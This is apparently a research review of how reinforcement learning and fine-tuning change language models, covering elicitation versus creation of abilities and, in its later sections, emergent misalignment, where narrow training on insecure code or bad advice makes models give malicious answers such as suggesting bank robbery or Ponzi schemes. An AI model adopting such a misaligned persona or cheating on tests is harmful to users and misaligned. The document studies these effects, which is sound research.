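Here ℓ is the number of bits needed to send answer yᵢ to question xᵢ using the model from just before it trained on that answer, n is the number of answers, and L(θ*) is the average number of bits needed per answer to new questions using the final model. Suppose the first 20 answers take 3 bits each, the next 80 take 0.5 bits each, and answers to new questions also take 0.5 bits each. The measure is then 20 × 2.5 = 50 bits. If the answers are random, the measure is about zero, because nothing the model learns helps with new questions.

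In the experiments that Donoway and colleagues summarise, the information gained per token fell steadily as the dataset grew when training elicited a skill the model already had, but rose at first when training taught a new one. Their best evidence comes from teaching models a component skill beforehand, such as multiplication in operator notation. Training on a task that had looked like teaching then began to look like elicitation, and the information thresholds fell by a factor of 10 to 100. *Bits That Count* (2026) adds that a few bits from a single example can sometimes elicit much of a model's best performance.

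Adapters also fell behind full training above roughly 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trainable parameter for elicitation, and above about 1 bit for teaching. By the elicitation threshold, the three-million-parameter adapter that Thinking Machines used should fall behind somewhere between 30,000 and 300,000 bits. The verdicts could have supplied as many as 320,000 bits, slightly more than the top of that range, yet the adapter matched full training. Either the useful information was well below that maximum, or thresholds from supervised fine-tuning don't apply to RL, which Donoway and colleagues did not study.

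Excess description length measures how much better the model predicts but doesn't show how it does so. It is an average over the test distribution, so a rule that saves Δ bits on a fraction π of inputs contributes only about πΔ bits per example. Like an average KL divergence, the measure could therefore miss a goal that affects only very rare conversations.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

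In 2023, Zhou and colleagues found that training on 1,000 examples could make a base model good at following instructions. They proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis: a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and later training teaches it which format to use with people. This is similar to the selection view, but it concerns skills rather than characters.

Because words like "knowledge" and "format" are vague, Vergara-Browne and colleagues restate the hypothesis in terms of program length. The complexity of a task T at performance δ, written C(T_δ), is the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ. C(T_δ | θ) is the length of the shortest such program when it can also use a model's weights θ. The hypothesis is then that many practical tasks have a large C(T_δ) but a small C(T_δ | θ). The difference between the two is the information the model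 contains about the task.

Nobody can compute the shortest program, so the researchers looked for short ones. They wrote programs containing compressed training data, adapter weights or prompts, and recorded each program's length and score. A program of 4,358 bits (545 bytes) raised the 32-billion-parameter model Olmo3 to 72.2% on GSM8K, where none of the three base models scored above 30%. Reaching 78.4% took a program of about 1.2 million bits, which is about 275 times as long. The shortest programs on their curves were generally prompts, which don't change any weights.

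Post-training greatly reduced the number of bits needed to reach high scores. The seven-billion-parameter base version of Olmo3 needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best GSM8K score, while programs longer than 10,000 bits hardly improved the post-trained version's score. However, the post-training data included GSM8K's training problems, which could explain part of the difference.

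These figures are upper limits, since a shorter program may exist. The researchers also couldn't estimate C(T_δ), the program length without a model, so they couldn't measure how much information pretraining supplied. They don't count Python's libraries in the length, which makes the programs look shorter but seems reasonable when comparing ways of adapting the same model.

"Superficial" may also be the wrong word for a change that takes few bits. Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* accepts that post-training draws out existing abilities, but objects to the label because different data could have a far greater effect on performance and behaviour. Goals are similar, since a prompt that tells a capable model to maximise engagement above all else is a very short program that could have serious consequences. People on both sides of the debate about post-training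 can accept that such a goal takes few bits to specify. They disagree about whether training ever specifies a goal that we could not predict from the Assistant's character.

### What counts as within reach

*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) defines a model's accessible support as the set of behaviours it can produce in practice, within a given budget of sampling, search and training. Li and Liu say that post-training elicits a capability if it makes behaviours in this set more likely, and creates one if it changes the set.

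Their argument uses the optimum of KL-penalised RL from earlier. For two answers a and b,

log[π*(a) / π*(b)] = log[π₀(a) / π₀(b)] + [r(a) − r(b)] / β.

A rare answer overtakes a common one when its advantage in reward, divided by β, exceeds the natural log of how many times rarer it was at the start. Suppose answer a starts out a million times rarer than answer b, but a earns a reward of 1 and b earns nothing. With β = 0.1, b remains about 45 times as likely as a, but with β = 0.05, a becomes about 485 times as likely as b. That is a large change in the model's behaviour, but Li and Liu would still call it elicitation if the base model could produce a with enough sampling.

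On this account, when a task takes a chain of unlikely steps, reweighting finished answers can't help if the model never finishes one. Training then needs something that preserves partial progress, such as search, rewards for intermediate steps or tools. With that, RL can help create a capability. If the base model gives a behaviour no probability, training needs new information.

The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments. Whether a training run counts as elicitation under its definition depends on the sampling budget. A model that gives an answer with a probability of one in a thousand will probably not produce it in ten samples, but almost certainly will in 10,000, so two researchers using different budgets could classify the same training run differently. The definition also fits skills better than goals. Deleting the user's files was one of the toy planner's possible actions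 even before its goal was reversed. Reversing the goal changed which action it preferred, and the definition would count that as elicitation.

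## Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or makes existing ones likelier

If RL only makes a base model's existing abilities likelier to appear, we should expect a small weight update, since even a prompt can shift those odds. But if RL regularly adds abilities, the model may have learned a lot even when the update is small. Neither result would settle where a trained model's goals come from, because abilities are not goals. Abilities are much easier to test, though, and they give some idea of how much new computation RL can build.

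### Two tokens in place of reinforcement learning

Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, improved base models without changing any weights. They wrote the first two tokens of each answer themselves and let the model continue, a technique called prefilling. If an answer to problem x opens with c and continues with y, its probability is

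p(c, y | x) = p(c | x) p(y | x, c).

RL could make good openings more likely, or it could improve how the model continues after a given opening. Prefilling fixes the opening, so it shows how good the base model's continuations already are.

To choose an opening, the researchers started with the 20 that a base model was most likely to write. With each opening, they sampled 16 answers to each of 30 practice problems. They then picked the opening whose answers agreed with each other most, so they didn't need an answer key. This was a period and a blank line followed by "Okay" for Olmo-3-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and "Alright" followed by a comma for Qwen3-14B. The table gives Olmo's accuracy on a single attempt.

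| Test | Base model | Base model with the two tokens | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 42.2% | 77.9% | 75.0% |
| GSM8K | 45.1% | 85.9% | 60.5% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 50.2% | 69.8% | 68.5% |
| AMC 2023 | 30.9% | 59.5% | 66.2% |
| AIME 2025 | 11.8% | 22.7% | 30.0% |
| AIME 2024 | 12.0% | 23.3% | 35.2% |

The two tokens did at least as well as RL on the first three tests, but on the two AIME competitions, the hardest tests in the table, they recovered only 49% and 60% of RL's gain. RL may have added something on hard problems that a good opening does not supply. Qwen3-14B showed no such gap, scoring 30.0% on AIME 2024 with its opening and 26.6% after RL. However, its RL run had only 300 steps, which may have been too few to add much.

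Longer answers do not explain the gains. The two tokens lengthened Olmo's average answer from about 4,800 tokens to 6,700, but ten random openings also lengthened the answers and gave only 27% to 47% accuracy.

Olmo's ordinary answers show why the opening matters so much. Without any help, the model began 29% of its answers to MATH-500 with the period and blank line, and 71.6% of those were correct. Another 56% began with a period and a single line break, often followed by a bare answer, and only 24.8% of those were correct. The remaining 15% were correct 45.6% of the time. Overall accuracy is therefore

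0.29 × 71.6% + 0.56 × 24.8% + 0.15 × 45.6% ≈ 41.5%.

A model that always used the first opening, and changed in no other way, would score about 72%, close to the 75% that RL achieved. This would be pure selection, in the sense used earlier for personas, because only the probabilities of the openings would change. The 72% estimate would be too high if the model had used the blank line mostly on easy problems, but accuracy was 76.6% when the researchers forced that opening on every problem.

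In the researchers' own runs, RL raised the probability of the chosen opening from 14% to 65% in Olmo and from 4% to 58% in Qwen. When they gave the base and RL models the same text, the KL divergence between the models' next-token predictions peaked at the first two tokens of the answer and stayed small afterward. Small differences can add up over a long answer (0.001 nats per token comes to 5 nats over 5,000 tokens), so this measurement alone doesn't show that the continuations were equally good.

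A swap tests that more directly. Wang and colleagues let one version of Olmo write the opening and the other write the rest.

| Opening by | Continuation by | Accuracy on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Base model | 41.7% |
| Base model | RL model | 43.7% |
| RL model | RL model | 75.1% |
| RL model | Base model | 77.7% |

The last row is good evidence that the base model could already continue a response well enough to match the RL model on this test. The second row is harder to interpret because the researchers counted everything up to two tokens past the first blank line as the opening. By then, the base model may sometimes have written a wrong answer, which the RL model would have had to notice and correct.

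The gain from RL can also depend on the prompt. An RL-trained version of Olmo-3-32B scored 89.7% on MATH-500 with its training prompt, but 54.3% with a differently worded one. Adding the two tokens to the second prompt raised the score to 92.4%. RL had apparently taught the model when to reason carefully, but only for the wording used in training.

### What the weight update did

The same pattern appears in Olmo's weights. Wang and colleagues trained rank-64 adapters and split each update into its routes. In the last feed-forward matrix, the two leading routes made up 55.9% of the update's squared norm, and their output patterns pointed towards variants of "Okay" and blank lines. They then measured how strongly each route responded as the model began its answer. On average, the responses were about as concentrated as if 1.6 equally strong routes had carried them all. In the second half of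 the network, the two most active routes in a matrix usually pushed towards "Okay" or a line break.

This fits Cai and colleagues' finding that one direction of an RL update can produce most of its gain. But the researchers looked for activity at the start of the answer, where they already knew the model had changed, so routes that matter only in the middle of a proof would not show up.

They also tested the explanation by editing the weights directly. The edit changed one matrix, in the last layer, along

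ΔW ∝ GC⁻¹,

where G is the direction that most quickly makes the opening likelier, and C records which inputs the matrix usually receives from ordinary text. Multiplying by C⁻¹ reduces the edit's effect on such text. Using ten practice problems, the researchers scaled the edit until the model wrote the chosen opening 95% of the time. Accuracy came close to that of prefilling in both Olmo and Qwen, while Olmo's perplexity on web text rose by just 0.04%. Changing one matrix was therefore enough to reproduce most of what RL did for MATH-500, and the edit taught the model no mathematics.

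### How "chicken" became a cue for reasoning

Beginning an answer with "Okay" works because of Olmo's earlier training. Before releasing the base model, its developers mid-trained it on selected text that included synthetic reasoning traces (worked solutions written by models), 83% of which began with "Okay". Wang and colleagues repeated a shortened mid-training after replacing "okay" with "chicken" throughout the text. A model trained on the original text scored 2.4% on MATH-500 when it had to begin with "Chicken", and on one algebra problem it invented a question about chicken nuggets. A model trained on the edited text scored 37.2%, about the same as with "Okay". After full-length mid-training on edited text, the score was 76.9%.

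"Okay" kept working after the replacement, probably because the model had already learned the association in pretraining. But when the researchers also changed the label "Question:" to "Okay," in short question-and-answer documents, a model that began its response with "Okay" usually wrote a new question instead of solving the given one, and its accuracy fell to 0.2%.

The edits show that the cue comes from training data, not the word's meaning. They also complicate the idea that the ability was "already there". Olmo's base model was trained on long solutions written by other models. If those models had been trained with RL, then RL may have created some of the ability that it later seemed only to draw out. The result still shows what RL added to Olmo, but not what it would add to a model trained only on human writing.

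The cues also affected refusals. With the blank line and "Okay", the base Olmo model gave harmful responses to 0.2% of unsafe requests. With "Okay" and a comma on the same line as the prompt, the rate was 42.4%. A few tokens can affect which of its existing behaviors a model shows, just as they can affect whether it reasons carefully.

The large effects appeared in Olmo, Qwen3 and SmolLM3 base models. In these comparisons, RL started directly from the base model. None of the openings the researchers tried helped Llama 3.1 8B, and the best one for Qwen2.5-Math-7B added only two or three points. The researchers caution that pipelines with several stages of post-training may add abilities that a cue can't bring out.

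### What repeated sampling shows

A more general test gives the base model many attempts. Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose a base model has a 2% chance of solving each problem in a set, and after RL it has a 90% chance on four fifths of the problems and no chance on the rest. With one attempt per problem, the RL model scores 72% and the base model 2%. With 256 attempts per problem, where one success is enough, the RL model scores 80% and the base model 99.4%.

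Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this crossover in mathematics, programming and image-based problems. RL models did better with one attempt, but their starting models caught up and usually overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about nine points higher than its RL version at 128 attempts. In another run, RL raised accuracy on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, but the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell. Six RL algorithms gave similar results.

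Repeated sampling can exaggerate what a model knows, because a lucky guess counts as a solution. Every answer on the AIME is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the models' solutions to problems they rarely solved. On GSM8K, the base model had reached the right answer to 25 such problems, and for 24 of them at least one of its solutions used valid reasoning. The same was true of five of the six AIME 2024 problems they could judge. The programming results are also hard to explain by luck, since a program must pass a whole set of tests.

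They also found that, on two AIME problems, the base model gave the RL model's solutions about the same probability per token as its own likelier solutions. This supports the view that RL selects existing solutions, but two problems is a very small sample. The programming and image experiments started from models that already had some post-training, so they show what RL added to those models rather than to base models.

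*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar result for a small Qwen mathematics model. On 29 school problems, the base model's most likely answer was wrong and the RL model's was right. However, the base model solved all 29 within 64 samples, and 23.5% of its single attempts were correct. The paper finds that short RL runs mostly improve formatting, while sustained training adds a modest gain in reasoning.

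### Longer training and rarer successes

*ProRL* argues that RL can greatly expand a model's reasoning in areas that its earlier training covered poorly. It is a strong test case because its RL training was long and varied and changed most of the model's weights. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compared ProRL's models with their starting model, which had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's answers, using 1,024 to 16,384 attempts per question, depending on the test.

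For ProRL's second version, they sorted 3,404 questions by whether each model had solved them at least once.

| Solved by | Questions |
|---|---|
| Both models | 2,388 |
| Only the ProRL model | 48 |
| Only the starting model | 175 |
| Neither | 793 |

By this count, RL lost more than three questions for each one it gained. With more attempts, the starting model also solved some questions that only the RL-trained model had seemed able to solve. On a hard graph-colouring task, ProRL's first version was right 96% of the time on one attempt, compared with 12% for the starting model, but both solved every question when given 2,048 attempts.

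On three other tasks (a pattern puzzle, a task about moving boxes and a larger version of the graph-colouring task), however, the first version kept its lead up to the largest number of attempts that Wu and colleagues report. These results are the best evidence in this comparison that RL can produce solutions that were out of practical reach, but they don't prove that the starting model could never find them. If a model fails n times in a row, we can be 95% confident only that its chance of success on each attempt is below about 3/n, which is about one in 5,500 for 16,384 failures.

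The 48 gains are weaker evidence than the three tasks, because chance can produce both gains and losses. If a model has a 1/n chance of solving a question on each attempt, it has a 63% chance of solving it within n attempts. If two identical models each made n attempts, there would be a 23% chance that only the first solved it, and the same chance that only the second did. About 200 such questions would therefore give 48 apparent gains even if RL had changed nothing. They would also give about 48 apparent losses, so chance alone does not explain the 175 observed. Sampling the 48 questions again would show which gains are real.

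RL may lose solutions because it keeps rewarding the ones the model already finds. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) doesn't have that limit, because it trains the model on example solutions. Wu and colleagues trained the same Qwen mathematics model on the same dataset with SFT and with DAPO, an RL method, and allowed 256 attempts per question. The SFT model solved at least as many questions as the base model on all six tests, while the DAPO model solved fewer than the base model on four. Yue and colleagues found that a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 also beat its base model at every number of attempts they tried.

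Combining help from a teacher with RL can also expand what a model solves. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) uses repeated sampling to find problems at or beyond the model's limit, provides teacher help on them, and then applies RL. This raised both pass@1 and pass@256 for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. But the new solutions came partly from the teacher, so the result doesn't show that a model could learn them through RL on its own attempts alone.

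### Combining skills

RL might add abilities by combining skills that the base model already has. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) studies Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. It represents each solution as a tree whose branches are smaller calculations. After RL, models solved puzzles with more numbers than they had seen in training, using tree shapes that were also new to them. The models learned shallow, balanced trees first and still struggled with some lopsided ones.

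*Composition-RL* (2026) gives a larger example. It chains problems together so that the answer to one is needed for the next. RL on chains of two led to higher accuracy on chains of three than RL on single problems did. Accuracy was 69.4% instead of 40.3% in a four-billion-parameter model, and 78.4% instead of 58.5% in a 30-billion-parameter one. But the models trained on single problems could already solve many of the longer chains, so the gain was mostly in reliability.

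Training on separate skills doesn't always lead a model to combine them. In *OMEGA* (2025), RL often raised accuracy on separate mathematical skills above 69%, but the models almost always failed when a problem needed two of them together. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) also finds that training on single skills may not be enough to teach a model to combine them, but that training on combined tasks carries over to the single skills.

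The results of RL also depend on which methods a model has already learned. *Select and Improve* (2026) used SFT to teach models to reason forward, backward, or both ways at random, then applied RL. The models trained on one method learned to apply it to somewhat longer problems, but their accuracy levelled off at about 50% to 60%. The model trained on both did better because it learned during RL which method suited each kind of problem. This suggests that RL extended the methods learned in SFT and improved the choice between them, but did not add a missing one.

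These results don't rule out that the base model would occasionally have found the combined solutions. The distinction between adding an ability and making it likelier may also matter less as tasks get longer. If a task has 100 steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time, it finishes without an error about once in 38,000 attempts. If RL raises the success rate of each step to 99.9%, the model finishes without an error 90% of the time. This would look like a new ability to anyone testing the whole task, even though RL only made each step more reliable.

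### When the behaviour starts out too rare

RL can reinforce only what the model happens to produce. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters by rewarding models for writing one particular film quotation. The reward was sparse, meaning a model earned nothing unless it wrote the quotation exactly.

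| Model | Probability before RL | Probability after RL |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% |

The models differ in other ways, so the researchers also changed the starting probability within each model. After SFT raised Qwen3-8B's probability of producing the quotation from zero to 42.8%, the same RL raised it to 100%. RL had no effect on Qwen2-7B after they trained it to avoid the quotation. These comparisons show that the starting probability caused the difference.

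The way GRPO works explains the threshold, because a group of answers with no successes gives no signal. If a model succeeds 3.52% of the time, a group of 16 answers has a 44% chance of containing at least one success. At 0.48%, that chance falls to 7%.

A dense reward, which gives credit for partial progress, can help. When Clay and colleagues rewarded Qwen3-1.7B for getting closer to the quotation, it wrote the quotation nearly half the time. They then trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on a single AIME problem. Its accuracy rose from 3.9% to 10.2% when the reward depended only on the final answer, and to 92.2% when a judge also gave credit for five steps of the known solution.

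Clay and colleagues conclude that dense rewards can teach behaviour that the starting model almost never shows, but their results support a weaker claim. The starting model solved the AIME problem in 3.9% of attempts, which gives it a 99.4% chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues would therefore count the problem as already solvable. When Clay and colleagues suppressed the model's rate of correct answers to 0% before RL, accuracy stayed at 0% even with the dense reward, although the model learned some of the steps. The dense reward also gave the model information about how to solve the problem, which a check of the final answer would not provide.

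Another of their experiments supports the idea that RL can improve a model just by reinforcing its existing habits. They gave a Qwen mathematics model random rewards on 100 mathematics prompts, and its accuracy rose on two mathematics tests. The rewards didn't depend on which answers were right, so the improvement must have come from habits the model already had. The same treatment cut the accuracy of a version of Olmo 3 on school mathematics from 86% to about 32%, so reinforcing existing habits evidently helps only if those habits are good.

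### Features after SFT and RL

Looking inside the models could show whether RL adds new concepts or uses old ones differently. In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen base models with SFT and with RL on the same mathematics data, and used crosscoders to compare the features of the base, SFT and RL models.

Most features were common to all the models. SFT added many that were nearly absent from the base model and suppressed others, while RL added few. The features most specific to SFT appeared early and mostly remained, while those most specific to RL kept changing between checkpoints until near the end. A Llama model showed the same contrast.

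RL adds few new features, which fits the selection view, but a crosscoder can miss important changes because it finds what a network represents more easily than new connections between existing representations. For example, the edit that reversed the toy planner's goal added no features.

Shi and colleagues also looked for the features behind RL's gains outside mathematics. They compared each base model with its RL version on questions that only the RL version got right, and found 50 features in one pair and 16 in the other that were consistently more active after RL. Switching these features off made the RL models fail on 14% to 46% of the questions. Strengthening them in the base models led those models to answer 12.5% to 56% correctly.

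This suggests that the base models already had much of the necessary knowledge, but the choice of questions exaggerates the effect. The base model had answered all of them wrongly, so any disturbance to it could only raise its score. Since the questions were mostly multiple-choice, even random changes to its answers would have corrected many of them. Similarly, any damage to the RL model could only lower its score. The researchers also found effects in the same direction on two tests they had not used to choose the features, which is better evidence.

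The base models' original scores also suggest that some of the gains did not require new knowledge. One model scored 20.1% on a five-choice test of common sense, close to the 20% expected from guessing, and RL on mathematics raised its score to 50.5%. The other scored 77.6% before RL and 76.1% after. The first model may simply have been bad at giving its answers in the expected form.

### How much reinforcement learning frontier models receive

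Most of this evidence comes from open models with at most 32 billion parameters and fairly small amounts of RL. In Wang and colleagues' own runs, each model generated about 154,000 answers of at most 4,096 tokens, or no more than 630 million tokens in total, while Olmo's mid-training alone used 100 billion tokens. DeepSeek-R1-Zero generated about 35 times as many answers as each of Wang and colleagues' models, and ProRL's training was also much longer, but neither shows what happens when RL makes up a large part of a frontier model's training.

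The share of frontier training compute that now goes to RL therefore matters, but none of these studies measures it, and outsiders depend on what developers disclose. Even a reliable figure would not show how far the weights moved, because RL spends much of its compute generating answers rather than updating the weights, and the size of the update also depends on the learning rate and the optimiser.

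No one has published a comparison of a closed frontier model's weights before and after RL. Outsiders can't make one because they don't have the weights. Developers could publish the relative norm, sparsity and stable rank of the update from each training stage without releasing the weights. To show whether RL had added abilities, they would also need to test the pre-RL model, with many attempts at each task and the best openings and prompts they could find.

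## What very small trained changes do to character and goals

Tests of mathematical skill are weak evidence about a model's goals. Emergent misalignment, in which bad behaviour learned in narrow training spreads to unrelated situations, is more relevant. A very small weight update is sometimes enough to cause it.

Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025 when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 ordinary coding requests answered with insecure code. The answers didn't mention the flaws or any intent to harm, yet the trained model gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, put the rate at about 20% of answers for GPT-4o and 50% for the later GPT-4.1. An open 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model, trained with rank-32 adapters, was misaligned in only 4.7% of its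 coherent answers, and in 6.6% when Drake and Eberstadt repeated the run.

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found the same effect with wrong answers in eight other subjects, from health to car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Training on correct answers in the same subjects did not cause the effect. When trained on wrong answers, a version of GPT-4o without safety training became about as misaligned as the ordinary one, so the cause can't simply be that fine-tuning undoes safety training.

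### A single rank-one adapter

Turner and colleagues (2025) reduced the trained change to one rank-one adapter. Rao, Gong and colleagues reproduced the effect in this setup in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), using a 14-billion-parameter Qwen chat model. They trained the model on risky financial advice and asked it eight harmless questions, 50 times each. The share of misaligned answers rose sharply soon after training began.

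Such an adapter adds one fixed output pattern, scaled by a · x, which measures how well the input x matches an input pattern a. The adapter is too simple to encode a detailed character or a planner, so the rest of the network must turn that one pattern into many different malicious answers.

Rao and colleagues doubt some of the finer claims about this setup. Turner and colleagues had reported a sharp switch partway through training, but Rao and colleagues saw the adapter's direction turn suddenly only in the first round, not in later rounds when they alternated between good and bad advice. At first, 40 examples of good advice seemed to remove the misalignment and even protect the model from further training on bad advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and once the researchers matched the lengths, training on bad advice made the model misaligned again. Wang and colleagues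 also report that just 200 benign examples removed the misalignment caused by insecure code. Such quick reversals would suggest that training only switches between existing characters, but Rao and colleagues' result shows that differences in the data, such as answer length, can easily exaggerate the effect.

### A shared direction, within limits

If different bad datasets activate the same character, they should change a model's activations in similar ways. Soligo and colleagues (2025) tested this by averaging a model's activations over its misaligned answers and subtracting the average over its aligned ones, which gives a direction in activation space. The directions from models trained on different datasets had cosine similarities mostly above 0.8, as Li, Dai and colleagues note in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026). Removing a direction found in one model also suppressed misbehaviour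 in models trained on other data.

Li, Dai and colleagues found that the similarity between the directions depends on the format of the training data. In a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model, the average similarity was 0.77 between the directions from bad medical and bad financial advice, but −0.04 between those from bad medical advice and insecure code. Removing the medical model's own direction cut its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code direction from the same model raised the rate to 15.3%.

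Drake and Eberstadt found that even the agreement between advice datasets can be misleading. The directions for financial and sports advice had a similarity of 0.57, which fell to 0.04 after they corrected for components that most activations share. The strongest remaining overlap was 0.27, between code and medical advice. They describe a set of partly related directions rather than a single villain direction.

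Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for parts of the network that misaligned models share. They trained three copies of a three-billion-parameter Qwen model on bad medical, financial and sports advice. In each copy, they ranked 368 attention heads, the parts of a layer that carry information between tokens, by how far each pushed the activations towards misalignment. Three heads were in the top five for all three copies. They then replaced the outputs of each copy's top five heads with the original model's.

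| Training data | Misaligned answers | With the top five heads replaced | With random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The test used only nine questions, but the drop was large and the answers stayed coherent. Much of the misbehaviour seems to pass through a few existing attention heads that training has altered. All three datasets consisted of advice, so the result doesn't show whether training on insecure code would act through the same heads.

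### The sweep over adapter ranks

*Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?* (Cundy, 2025) suggested that the misalignment comes from limits on the update. An adapter with little capacity may be unable to learn the details of writing insecure code, so the easiest way to fit the data is to amplify a character who would write it. Cundy, of the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, calls this "method-acting". If this is right, misalignment should peak at intermediate capacity, because an adapter with almost no capacity would learn nothing and one with a great deal could learn the narrow skill.

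Cundy trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model with 18 adapter ranks from 2 to 512, using three random seeds for each. The error on unseen insecure code fell steadily as rank rose. Misalignment started low, peaked at a rank of about 50, and then fell. But the overall misalignment rate was only about 2%, and most of the misaligned answers came from two questions, one about the model's wish and one about making money fast. Misalignment remained statistically significant at high ranks, which Cundy concedes should not happen if limited capacity were the only cause.

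Drake and Eberstadt found a different pattern in the general-purpose Qwen model of the same size.

| Adapter rank | Misaligned, all answers | Misaligned, coherent prose answers | Coherent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 15.8% | 79% |
| 8 | 7.4% | 10.9% | 86% |
| 32 | 5.1% | 6.6% | 92% |
| 64 | 1.3% | 3.1% | 93% |

Full training on the same data gave only 0.3%. The prose column matters because models trained on code often answer questions with code, which the judge doesn't count as misaligned. Rank one caused the most misbehaviour here, whereas Cundy's account predicts little effect at the lowest ranks. The rank-one model was also the least coherent, so some of its misbehaviour may come from cruder damage to the network.

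This pattern doesn't hold generally. Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers at most about 2% of the time at every rank. With bad medical advice, even full training made the 32-billion-parameter model give misaligned answers about 22% of the time. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) also found that rank hardly affects how far the effects of training on unsafe advice spread, but they used advice datasets and models of at most 14 billion parameters, and Drake and Eberstadt saw no rank effect under those conditions either. A small update can therefore cause broad misalignment, and in one setting it caused more than a large one, but low rank does not generally make misalignment broader.

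### An existing villain or a new pursuit

The edit may bring out a villainous character that the base model could already write, which would be reweighting in the terms used earlier. Or it may change what the model pursues everywhere, which would be closer to retargeting. Either change could produce malicious answers to a handful of questions.

If training activates a villainous character the model already had, researchers should find traces of that character before training and be able to bring it out by other means. Drake and Eberstadt found that their misalignment direction could separate misaligned from aligned answers in the base model. Given a random answer of each kind, it ranked the two correctly about 89% of the time. When they added a direction from one model to another that shared only its pretraining, the second model gave misaligned answers 2.8% of the time, compared with about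 1.1% for a random direction. The effect was small but appeared across all eight questions. Wang and colleagues found similar evidence in their models' written reasoning. After RL that rewarded bad answers, OpenAI's o3-mini sometimes wrote that it was playing a "bad boy" or "AntiGPT".

If a small trained change alters the model's goals, the misbehaviour should serve a consistent goal and continue when the model plays another character. Malicious answers to unrelated questions don't show such a goal. Robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme are what a stereotypical criminal would suggest, and the model gains nothing if the user follows the advice.

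Li, Dai and colleagues found that the change weakens with distance from the training data, whereas both readings, in their simplest forms, predict that it will appear everywhere. They measured how far each of 822 prompts lay from the average training prompt in the original model's activations. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average correlation between distance and malice was −0.73. When they rewrote the training content in a different format, for example by turning medical advice into code, misalignment fell by about half. *Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment Through the Lens of Data-Mediated Transfer* likewise finds that misalignment spreads more readily between prompts with a similar structure.

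Li, Dai and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment is not an evil persona, because models prompted to be evil showed no such pattern. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because the prompted models' average correlation of −0.08 comes from four models whose correlations ranged from −0.66 to +0.69. Some of them had strong patterns, but in opposite directions. The researchers also averaged malice over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the best layer, and both choices make the −0.73 correlation stronger than the relation for single prompts. A defender of the selection view can also say that training ties the villain to certain kinds of request. That is plausible, but the defender must then give up the idea that the model has simply become a different character.

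*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests persistence more directly by training a four-billion-parameter Qwen model to accept harmful requests. With no further instructions, the training raised its acceptance rate from 0% to 100%. When a system prompt told it to refuse such requests, it still accepted 26%, while the original model accepted none. The trained tendency therefore partly survived an opposing instruction. However, a malicious system prompt made the original model accept 76%, so most of the behaviour was available without this training.

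Zhao and colleagues then trained 120 models, each to show one of four habits, such as mentioning goblins or cheating on coding tests, under different system prompts. Habits spread further when the training prompt put the model in a state close to its default assistant. Distance from that state correlated with how contained the habit stayed, at 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for a Llama model. The researchers propose that a shared default persona influences all the others, so a change to it spreads, while a change to a more distant persona stays local. If they are right, a trained trait can outlast a change of role and still belong to a persona, so persistence alone is not evidence of a goal outside every persona.

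### Why the broad solution is easier

A model can learn broad misbehaviour from training data that only call for a narrow kind. Soligo and colleagues (2026) argue that this happens because the broad solution fits the data with lower loss than the narrow one. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* reports that none of the 29 learning-rate schedules tested on one model and dataset improved broad alignment while keeping the training loss as low.

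A rank-one adapter shows one way that training on a narrow subject could change a model's behaviour on others. The adapter's effect is proportional to a · x, where x is its input and a is a vector learned in training. Suppose, with invented numbers, that x has two coordinates, one for "someone wants advice" and one for "the subject is medical". A medical question is (3, 1), a financial question is (3, 0) and a coding request is (0, 0). Training on medical questions pushes a towards the average training input, so let a = (3, 1). Then a · x is 10 for medical questions, 9 for financial ones and 0 for code. The adapter acts on financial questions at 90% of its strength on medical questions, although no training example mentioned money, and has no effect on code.

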